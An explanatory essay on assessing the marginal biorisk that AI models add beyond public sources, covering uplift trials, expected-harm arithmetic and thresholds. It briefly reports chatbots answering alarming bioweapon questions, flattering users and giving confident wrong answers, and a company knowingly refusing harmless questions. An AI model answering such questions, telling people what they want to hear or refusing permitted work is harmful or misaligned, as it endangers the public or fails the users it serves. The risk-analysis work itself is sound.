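# Pathogen information from public sources and from AI models: how to judge the added risk

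## What is public about dangerous pathogens and what an AI model adds

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease. Scientists have studied dangerous pathogens for well over a century, mainly to diagnose, treat and prevent disease, and have published much of what they learned. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, anyone with an internet connection has also been able to ask about this research using a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. This knowledge is dual-use, meaning that what helps a vaccine developer could also help someone cause an outbreak deliberately. Governments and AI companies therefore want to know whether a model that discusses pathogens makes such an attack more likely. They cannot tell from the model's answers alone, because the person asking could have used a search engine or a library instead.

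The central question about AI and pathogens is how much further a person would get with a model than with public sources alone. Specialists call any danger that the model adds to those sources its marginal risk. Judging this risk is like judging the value of a tutor in violin making who has read every book on the subject and answers at any hour, but is sometimes confidently wrong. One would compare a violin built using books, plans, films of violin makers at work and the tutor's help with one built using the same sources but no tutor.

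### What scientists publish, and why

Genetic sequences are the most orderly kind of public information about pathogens. A sequence is the string of chemical letters that makes up an organism's genes, and laboratories deposit sequences in shared databases. The National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) reported that the complete genomes of more than 100 disease-causing microbes were already public. A committee of scientists wrote the report after US agencies, including the CIA, asked whether this openness was wise. By then, most journals required authors to deposit genome data before publication, and the US government required the same of most research it funded.

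The committee advised against any change, mainly because the data most worth hiding from an attacker are also the data that other scientists most need for vaccines and treatments. It also argued that a sequence is dangerous only when someone has both the sophisticated skills to exploit it and the intent to do harm. This second argument depends on few people having those skills, but the committee expected them to spread.

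The Covid-19 pandemic showed how openly sharing pathogen data can speed up a response. At the end of December 2019, Chinese health authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. Scientists shared the first sequences of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and a diagnostic test was available three days later, according to Carter, Yu and colleagues in *Global genomic surveillance strategy for pathogens with pandemic and epidemic potential 2022–2032* (2022). Health agencies then used further sequences to track how the virus changed and spread. In its 2022 guiding principles, the World Health Organization (WHO) called such sharing critical for preventing, detecting and responding to epidemics, and useful for tracking drug resistance. WHO still encouraged prompt release on publicly accessible platforms in *Attributes and principles of genomic data-sharing platforms supporting surveillance of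 pathogens* (2025). Governments are now negotiating a system that would tie the rapid sharing of pathogens and their sequences to fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. They aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Research papers contain a different kind of information, the methods by which scientists got their results. Authors describe their methods so that readers can judge whether a finding is trustworthy and try to repeat it, but in practice the descriptions are thin. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the experiments was described in enough detail to design a repeat, so the team had to write to the original authors.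 They were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and did not reply or gave no help for 32%. Two thirds of the new protocols needed changes once laboratory work began, even though reviewers had approved them, and the team finished 50 of the 193 experiments.

These were cancer studies, and replicating a study faithfully is a stricter goal than getting a technique to work somehow. But *Promoting reusable and open methods and protocols (PRO-MaP) can improve methodological reporting*, an article written to promote fuller descriptions of methods, reports that essential details are often missing across the life sciences. A paper can be public and still leave most of its readers unable to carry out the method it describes.

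Other public material fills some of the gap. Review articles bring together the findings of many papers. Teaching videos show how a trained person handles equipment, which is hard to convey in writing, and working scientists answer one another's practical questions on discussion forums. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, observed 153 people with little laboratory experience using such sources over eight weeks. Everyone had search engines, an online encyclopedia, videos and read-only access to forums, and about half also had language models. Both groups named videos as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

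Almost nobody publishes this information with an attack in mind. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) points out that basic research advances in small steps, which makes it very difficult to decide in advance which findings to protect. The tools that could make a pathogen harder to fight often also help to develop countermeasures.

### How a model learns from public text

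Developers build a language model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks. They first collect text from across the internet and clean it, and at this point they can remove passages they consider dangerous. The text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions about biology, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

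The next step is pre-training. The program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and slightly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to improve later predictions. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further by rewarding useful answers and penalising bad ones, and can also teach it to refuse harmful requests. The finished product may include a web search tool and filters that block some questions or answers.

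Training produces a set of weights. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training text, but it has no documents to consult unless it searches the web. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to trace particular answers back to the training text. For two models, they estimated how much each of five million sampled training documents had raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple math problems.

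The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answers to the mathematics questions, even when the right answer appeared elsewhere in the sample. For those questions, the influential documents tended to show how to do the same type of calculation with different numbers, and each contributed only a little. So the models had learned a procedure from many worked examples and applied it to a new case. School mathematics is very different from microbiology, and the sample was a small part of the training text, but the result makes it plausible that a model can give a correct solution nobody has written down.

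*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) investigated whether a model could use hints left in other documents to rebuild a dangerous fact that developers had deleted from its training text. The researchers used the identity of a city as a stand-in for such a fact. They gave a model extra training on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, without ever naming the place. When asked, the model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and give its country and a typical food. The results suggest that models can sometimes rebuild a deleted fact, but success was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated patterns. The model had seen about 5,000 tidy statements per city, whereas real hints would be sparse and messy. Newer models can also combine information from several web pages more directly, by searching as they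 work through a problem in explicit steps.

The Virology Capabilities Test provides some evidence from biology too. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, and its designers meant the answers to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, as Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of the experts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The test is written, so these scores don't show how well a beginner could use the same answers in a laboratory.

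When a model gives an answer that isn't published anywhere, no editor, reviewer or forum reader has corrected it. According to the same survey, even leading models give confident but wrong answers at significant rates, and beginners are the least able to notice. Hong and colleagues read their participants' conversations and found that the models gave good step-by-step guidance for one laboratory task but made frequent errors on another, which depended on exact technical details.

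### The kinds of help a model can give

A model can help in the same ordinary ways as the violin maker's tutor. It can help a beginner find information by pointing to a source or supplying the right search term, which beginners often do not know. It can summarise a long treatise and translate a foreign language or specialist jargon into plain words. It can combine sources by explaining why three books give different thicknesses for the same piece of wood and which figure suits the instrument being made. It can also check the beginner's plan for missing steps and troubleshoot problems, such as by suggesting from a photograph why a seam has opened.

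A reader with enough time could find, summarise and translate the sources alone. Combining them takes judgement that a beginner may lack. Checking and troubleshooting depend on the learner's own work, so no page written in advance can provide them. Before language models, the learner needed an expert friend, a teacher or a willing stranger on a forum for these.

Anthropic considers this last difference the most important. It argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck on an unfamiliar process. Anthropic sells AI assistants and benefits if they seem capable, but outside researchers describe the help similarly. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says AI can help people search the literature, reason through procedures, troubleshoot, and make up for know-how that used to take decades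 of experience. It considers the most immediate risk of misuse to be that this help lowers barriers for inexperienced people.

People with access to models do use them this way. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with language models sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the model to analyse. They searched the web less than participants without models, but they kept watching videos. Over the weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

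### What an attack would need besides information

Information about a pathogen does not provide the materials or equipment an attacker would need. The attacker would also need skill and the intent to do harm.

Materials and equipment are physical, so a model can at most give advice about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts regard them as serious obstacles for a novice, because many of the materials are regulated. Virologists cited by Ho and Berg add that a suitable laboratory is expensive to build and run, and hard to acquire without attracting attention. But many people already work in such laboratories. Anthropic also argues that cheaper and more standardised biotechnology has weakened the material barriers that once protected the public, though nobody had planned them as safeguards. If so, the remaining protection depends more than it used to on how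 hard it is to get the necessary information and skill.

Skill is harder to separate from information. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing or watching and find difficult to write down. Laboratory workers, for example, rely on small visual cues and on habits that papers' methods sections leave out. Some of this could be put into words if someone made the effort or a learner asked the right question, and a model may help with that. Manual skill comes only with practice. Ho and Berg doubt that it is as decisive as the firmest sceptics believe, but they accept that written tests cannot measure it.

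Trial results so far fit this division. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on written biology tasks as novices with only the internet. However, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed a sequence of real laboratory work.

Intent to do harm comes from the person, and nearly everyone who reads about pathogens, or asks a model about them, is a student, a patient, a health worker or merely curious. People who might want to do harm range from lone individuals to organised groups and states, and the National Academies stress that they differ widely in motive, resources and technical knowledge. A state programme may already employ experts who know what a model could explain. A lone individual's main obstacle may be the lack of a laboratory,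 which better explanations would not solve. A model would matter most to someone who had the intent, materials and equipment but lacked the knowledge to use them.

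## Counterfactual and marginal risk

How much a model matters to such a person depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the person had no access to the model and everything else were the same. What the person could achieve in that case is the baseline, like the violin built without the tutor.

Researchers can't observe the same person's first attempt both with and without the model, so they compare similar groups of people and call the difference in performance uplift. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), uplift in AI evaluation most often means a change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI, and the change may be beneficial or harmful. Marginal risk is the expected harm in a world with the model minus the expected harm in the same world without it. Absolute risk is the total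 expected harm from all sources. A model can have a low marginal risk in a very dangerous world because attackers there already had what they needed. It can also account for most of the absolute risk when that risk is still tiny.

### Expected harm with and without the model

Expected harm is an average over many imagined years like the present one. In its simplest form,

expected harm per year = N × p × H

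where N is the number of people who try in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm per success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, took this way of splitting up a risk from older fields of risk management. They made estimating the baseline a step of its own, before any estimate of what AI adds. Writing 0 for the world without the model and 1 for the world with it,

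marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × H₀)

When there are several kinds of attack, the total added risk is the sum of the differences for each kind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the points at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards, uses this method.

A model can change any of the three numbers. N rises if people who would have thought an attack was beyond them decide to try, p rises if the model corrects a mistake that would have ended an attempt, and H rises if the model makes a successful attack more damaging. A model that doubled all three would multiply expected harm by eight. The numbers can also fall. A model that helps scientists develop a vaccine sooner lowers H, so marginal risk could in principle be negative. Anterola and colleagues left defensive uses of AI out of their estimate for cyberattacks, so they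 call the result an upper bound.

When an attempt has several stages and all of them must succeed, p is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose a beginner has a 1 in 10 chance of working out what to do, and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing everything else (both numbers are invented). The overall chance is 1 in 10,000. A model that raised the first number to 9 in 10 would raise the overall chance ninefold, to 9 in 10,000. Better explanations alone could then raise it very little further. Anterola and colleagues caution that multiplying like this underestimates the overall chance when an attacker has several ways through a stage, since only one needs to work.

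### Why a ratio needs a baseline

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, such as "twice as accurate", but a ratio alone can mislead, as the following example shows, again with invented numbers. In both cases, 1,000 people make an attempt each year, and the model changes only their chance of success.

| | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model | Uplift | Expected events a year without the model | Expected events a year with the model | Events added |
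|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 5-fold | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Easier task | 1 in 100 | 1.1 in 100 | 1.1-fold | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The fivefold uplift adds one event every 25 years. The 1.1-fold uplift, which a small trial would probably miss, adds one every year. If N and H stay the same, the marginal risk equals the baseline risk multiplied by the ratio minus one, so a ratio means little without the baseline. Comparing the number of added events isn't enough either, because H may differ enormously. An extra 0.04 events a year that would each kill a million people is a greater danger than one extra event a year that would kill ten.

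Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The calculation starts with the number of people at different levels of training, then accounts for how many could do the laboratory work, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die. Righetti then assumed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped attackers plan. In this scenario, more people could succeed and a larger share of the less trained would try, but the deaths per epidemic stayed the same. The annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

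That is a sevenfold increase, but one of less than one percentage point. The 12,000 extra deaths are an average over many years with none and a rare year with perhaps millions. Righetti's 90% range is very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Eleven reviewers, some of them subject experts and some forecasters with strong records, gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it. In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities.

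Cyberattacks are closer to the easier task in the table, because they already happen all the time. Anterola and colleagues start from a baseline of about $500 billion of damage a year. In their illustrative calculation, a leading 2026 model would add about $68 billion, or only 14%, if anyone could use it. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, so the sevenfold increase and the 14% increase add harm of the same order of magnitude.

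A ratio from a trial does not translate directly into outbreak risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters and biologists to imagine a laboratory trial in which 25% of novices with AI models succeeded, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. The median forecast for a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the forecast risk. One likely reason is that the forecast included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with what novices can learn.

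All these biological figures are organised judgement. Analysts can check estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports and other records. For sophisticated biological attacks, however, Anterola and colleagues point out that N is close to zero, nobody has observed p for a complete attempt, and H is hypothetical, so they decline to calculate expected harm. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk so far. But analysts can't use it to determine whether the baseline is 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 100,000, and the same proportional uplift would add a hundred times as much risk in the first case.

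### When public information and a model strengthen each other

The formula compares a world with the model to one without it, and holds public information fixed. But each may make the other more useful. A model can explain a paper that a beginner could not follow, and the beginner can check the model's answer against the paper. Suppose that the risk, in invented units, is 1 with neither, 2 with either alone, and 10 with both. Adding either one when the other is already available raises the risk from 2 to 10, an increase of 8. These two increases sum to 16, but the total rise, from 1 to 10, is only 9.

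The arithmetic is correct. Each source adds 1 to the risk by itself, and the other 7 appear only when both are present. Each subtraction counts those 7 in full, so adding the two results counts them twice. Assigning 4.5 to each source would be a convention for sharing blame, and removing either one would still lower the risk by 8.

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem with disease. In a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976, several component causes produce an illness only in combination. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, suggests that smoking and oral contraceptives might both be component causes of a younger woman's heart attack. Neither could then be singled out as the cause, because the heart attack might not have happened if either had been absent. Even when nobody has both exposures, the shares of disease attributed to each can fail to add up to the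 share attributed to both together. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, one exposure accounts for 17% of cases and another for 38%, but the two together account for about 44%.

"Caused by" can also mean two things. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* draws on a distinction between excess cases, which would not have occurred without a given factor, and etiologic cases, in which the factor played some part. If an attacker used a model throughout but would have succeeded just as well with textbooks, the model would have played a part in the attack without adding to the number of attacks. An investigator who found the attacker's conversations with the model would learn how the attack came about, but not the marginal risk.

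Which figure to use depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't withdraw a century of published research, so the relevant figure in the example is 8. A journal editor deciding whether to publish when capable models already exist should also use 8. The total increase in risk since neither existed is 9. If the published research and the model were substitutes, so that either alone raised the risk to 10, neither would add any risk once the other existed, but the total increase would still be 9.

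### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open-weight AI models, whose files anyone can download and run. Developers can't recall these files after release, and people disagreed sharply about whether releasing them was reckless. Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations that release or host such models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The group adapted the steps from threat modelling, a method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how.

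The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and by what means. "A person without laboratory training, working alone" is specific enough to study, but "AI and biology" is far too broad. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without the model and, third, the existing defences, which for pathogens would include disease surveillance, vaccines and police work.

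The analyst looks for evidence that the model adds risk only at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that duplicates an existing risk by providing biological information available on Wikipedia. Existing defences may also deal with a new danger, as when an email filter stops a fraudulent message whether a person or a program wrote it. At the fifth step, the analyst considers how easily society could strengthen its defences, perhaps using the same models. The last step is to set out the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

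The procedure can find a low or a considerable marginal risk, depending on the misuse. For software that finds security flaws, the paper judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because the models had made skilled work easy and good defences were hard to find. The judgement about security flaws dates from early 2024, and the estimate by Anterola and colleagues suggests that it would not hold for the leading models of 2026.

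Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete, including the one on biology. They concluded that those studies could not by themselves show a marginal risk, not that they were wrong. A classroom exercise from 2023 illustrates the difficulty. Small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and the organisers concluded that the models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that no group did the same exercise using only the internet, so nobody knows how much of what the students learned from the chatbots they could have found with a search engine.

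Developers often rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to obtain harmful answers and usually stop once they succeed. Reports of these tests rarely include a comparison with ordinary web search, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

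Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even an assessment that follows all their steps does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate. If each of ten successive models raised the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase would look minor on its own, but together they would make the risk about 2.6 times as high.

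### An early attempt to measure a baseline

American weapons scientists once tried to measure a baseline directly, for nuclear weapons. By 1960 four countries had the bomb, and officials worried about which would be next, the "Nth country", but it was unclear how much protection secrecy gave. In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable people could produce a credible design from open literature alone. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has described how the experiment worked.

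The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published sources, computers and unclassified technical support, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because they could have learned from an expert's reaction that they were on the right track. The laboratory had expected the project to take one year, but it took three. It ended in 1967 with a hypothetical test, and the laboratory judged that the design would have worked.

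So the open literature was enough for a design, at least for these three physicists. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three could have done it. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and he placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not. They produced only a paper design. Building the bomb would have required a large industrial programme, and the National Security Archive still considers access to the nuclear material the most significant barrier.

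The experiment estimated what one small, highly trained team could achieve at the baseline. It had no second team with extra help, so it could not show how much any particular source of help would have added. A modern trial needs both groups. The rule about written contact is still useful, because a hint from an expert can raise the apparent baseline without anyone recording it.

### Deciding when a difference is large enough

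After a study measures the difference between two groups, someone still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. AI companies have tended to leave that threshold vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for promising to act on "material uplift" beyond public tools without defining how much uplift is material.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposed a rule that researchers can fix before they collect data. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most of the authors worked at Amazon, and the team tried the rule on a model before its release. The 527 participants had little training in the relevant science and wrote plans for fictional attacks. One group used only the internet, another had the model from the start,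 and a third wrote plans with only the internet on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

The researchers compared plans written from scratch with and without the model, and the third group's revised plans with its first versions. They counted uplift as material only if at least one measure, such as accuracy or the estimated chance of success, passed two tests in both comparisons. The difference had to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, at a 5% level made stricter to account for the number of measures. It also had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10 or ten percentage points on an estimated probability.

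The model produced material uplift for radiological attacks but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. In all four fields, though, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level more than 10% of the time, which exceeded a separate threshold. For biology, the figure was 19%. A model can therefore give expert-level answers without making people's plans measurably better than internet access alone would.

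The 10% requirement keeps trivial differences from counting, but it works badly for rare outcomes. On the lower of the experts' average ratings, biological plans made with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the model had raised the chance tenfold to reach 2.6%, the increase would have been less than three percentage points, too small to count. On this rating, the rule could not have detected a large relative increase in a small risk, the kind of increase that worries people most about pathogens.

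A rule based on ratios has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of the absolute increase. Anthropic has used a doubling of scores on written laboratory plans as a warning sign, and one of its models reached 1.97 times the baseline, according to Anterola and colleagues. Doubling a probability could mean a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, or from 30% to 60%. Righetti avoids choosing between ratios and differences by converting the trial result into expected harm and comparing it with the $100 billion that OpenAI's safety framework treats as severe. This defines the threshold by harm, but the result depends on estimates of how many people would try and how many would die, which no trial can supply.

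## The argument that AI adds nothing to what is already public

Some people think measuring the added risk is unnecessary because a model trained on public text can only repeat what is already public. The plainest official statement of this view is in *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the US Congress set up. The paper states that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, uses a similar argument against early regulation. It objects to treating chatbots as the only source of information that people can easily get elsewhere.

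Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The information is public.
2. Anyone who would misuse it could find and understand it without help.
3. The model says no more than its sources do.
4. Therefore, the model adds no risk.

The claim that anyone could find and understand the information looks weak, since most people can't follow a virology paper. A careful sceptic would apply it only to people who could make use of the information. Laboratory work takes patience, practice and judgement, and a person who has those can also learn to search and read the literature. Someone who gives up on the reading would have failed in the laboratory anyway. If so, the only people who need a model's explanations are those who couldn't use them.

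People who are skilled in the laboratory often cannot get what they need from the literature, though this version of the argument assumes they can. The professionals who tried to repeat prominent cancer experiments could not design a single repeat from the published description alone. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s under a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, points out that this scientist had relevant written procedures and still failed, perhaps partly through a basic misunderstanding. Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant able to give tailored instructions and troubleshoot might have changed the result, but accepts that the cult failed for other reasons too. The sceptic's argument therefore leaves out people who have training, a laboratory and bad intentions but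 lack particular pieces of knowledge.

### Available, findable, understandable and trustworthy

Information is public if it is somewhere anyone may look, but to use it, a person also has to find it, understand it and know whether to believe it.

Finding public information depends on knowing what to ask. Sandbrink noted in 2023 that a model, unlike a search engine, can bring up things the user did not know to ask about. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had this experience when an AI company hired him to test a model before its release. The model was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", he says in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). A beginner would presumably overlook more of the right questions than an expert like Relman.

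Information takes longer to understand when it is scattered across sources that each assume knowledge of the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the relevant information is already on the internet, but adds that AI models let novices access it and put it in context faster than searching does. Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he contrasts typing one question and getting a complete answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

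Public sources also contradict one another, and some are wrong. A model helps with this only if its judgement is better than the reader's, and for beginners it often isn't. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but asked for the right materials about as often. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had experts test two models from around the start of 2026, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. The models' answers lacked detail, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear.

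If novices could find and understand all the public information unaided, those with only the internet would do about as well on written biology tasks as those who also had a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were about four times as accurate. A careful sceptic can reply that few of these novices would have managed the laboratory work, but the sceptic is then relying on the difficulty of practical skills and has given up the claim that anyone can use the information.

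### Four hard cases

The claim that a model adds nothing to its sources is most convincing when the model repeats a single fact. It is harder to judge when the model does more than repeat facts, as four requests to the violin maker's tutor show.

Suppose a treatise on violins exists only in Italian, and the tutor translates it. Every statement in the translation was already public. A reader who doesn't know Italian could not use the original, but translation software and bilingual dictionaries existed before chatbots, so the tutor adds little beyond speed.

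Next, the tutor condenses forty articles about varnish into one page, in the order a maker needs the advice. Each fact was already public, but nobody had published that selection in that order. If someone has recently written a good review of the subject, the reader would lose little without the tutor. Otherwise, the reader would have to do weeks of work and might never finish.

A reader finds that two respected books give different thicknesses for the same piece of wood, and the tutor says one figure is a misprint. Both figures are public, but the correction may not be. If a journal has already published it, it was public but hard to find. If the tutor worked it out from how the wood behaves, it is new, and the reader has no published source to check it against. A confident but mistaken correction would leave the reader worse off than the unresolved contradiction.

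Finally, a seam opens overnight. The reader sends a photograph, and the tutor says that the glue was too cold. Published books explain how glue behaves at different temperatures, but they couldn't contain this diagnosis because the violin didn't exist when they were written. The reader also can't ask a book whether to take the whole instrument apart next.

The NSCEB staff paper says that models provide nothing new, but it also includes a table of what they can do. For amateurs, the table lists compiling information and summarising what is known, and for experts it adds tips for troubleshooting experiments. The statement and the table are consistent only if "information" means individual facts, and a person trying to get something done needs more than those.

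A small test shows how an answer can be both public and useful. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026) checked a chatbot's general account of a virus against the scientific literature and found that they broadly matched. The chatbot did not give complete instructions, but Alexe thought its account could still mean something to a person with training and a laboratory, because the model had gathered legitimate knowledge and made it accessible. Alexe did not check how quickly such a person could have gathered it from the literature, so the test does not show how much the chatbot added.

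### From "nothing new" to "no risk"

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a model can lead more people to try without providing any new information. Sandbrink warns that if AI assistants make laboratory work seem more achievable, more groups and individuals may attempt it, and one of them may succeed. The NSCEB staff listed a related danger, that amateurs might wrongly believe a model had taught them everything they needed. Most such people would fail, but some would not otherwise have started. A model can also save time, which matters if people tend to give up when progress is slow.

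Models could lower the risk in other ways. A wrong answer can waste an attacker's time, and a company can watch for suspicious conversations on its own service, whereas nobody watches a person reading a downloaded paper. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, New York Times, September 2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have helped to develop such weapons. The company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The scientists could presumably read the literature themselves, so their use of a model suggests that they found it helpful or convenient, but not that they would have failed without it.

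### When companies answer "this is public"

AI companies have used the argument in public. In 2026, scientists gave the New York Times more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had answered alarming questions about biological weapons, and the newspaper asked the companies to respond. A Google spokesperson said the company's biologists had judged the information in one set of conversations, from an earlier model, to be publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI similarly said that a man whom Indian police accused of planning an attack had, according to public reports, looked for information that was already accessible online.

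Other replies relied on different claims. OpenAI said that another conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm", which is a claim about marginal risk. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible text is very different from what a person would need to act. Her claim is about whether the text is enough to act on, which does not depend on whether it is already public.

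A claim about marginal risk needs a comparison with people who have only a search engine. The article reports no such comparison, either by the companies or by the scientists who raised the alarm. The transcripts show what the models wrote, but not what the same person could have found in an evening of searching. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the suggestions creative and realistic, and another thought that the logistical details could help skilled biologists to refine a plan. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

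Google also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, and Anthropic said it knowingly refuses some harmless ones as a precaution. The companies would have little reason to refuse if repeating public information could never add risk, so the refusals suggest that they are less sure of the argument than some of their replies imply.

### The argument that information is not what stops attackers

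Another sceptical argument is that attackers fail for lack of skill, materials or motivation, so better information would change little even if models told people things that nobody had ever published. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compares a virus to a fine Swiss watch and doubts that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together.

History gives this argument some support. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, who studies biosecurity at Georgetown University, says that people with the skills to carry out an attack don't necessarily want to. She adds that with so few attacks, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge has prevented more.

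The claim that information is only one obstacle among several can mean two things. Nearly everyone who tries may already know enough, in which case a model can't help them. Or nearly everyone may fail at a later step, in which case the risk is small but better information still raises it in proportion.

Attackers are rare among trained biologists, but the risk still grows in proportion to the number of people able to carry out an attack. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause a mass outbreak (an invented figure), and that the share is the same among people who could do it. The expected number of people with both the ability and the intent is then 0.03. If models increased the number of capable people to 300,000, the expected number would rise to 0.3.

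Whether models can enable more people to use public pathogen information depends on how much of the necessary skill is tacit. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand, and a chatbot barely affects it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of tricks that people could write down but usually don't. Communal tacit knowledge comes from bringing together several specialities. Sandbrink expects models to help with the last two. Götting came to a similar view after a model outperformed most of the virologists who took SecureBio's troubleshooting test. He suspects that people call some knowledge tacit because, unlike a model, they can't hold so many scattered pieces in their heads without years of experience to connect them.

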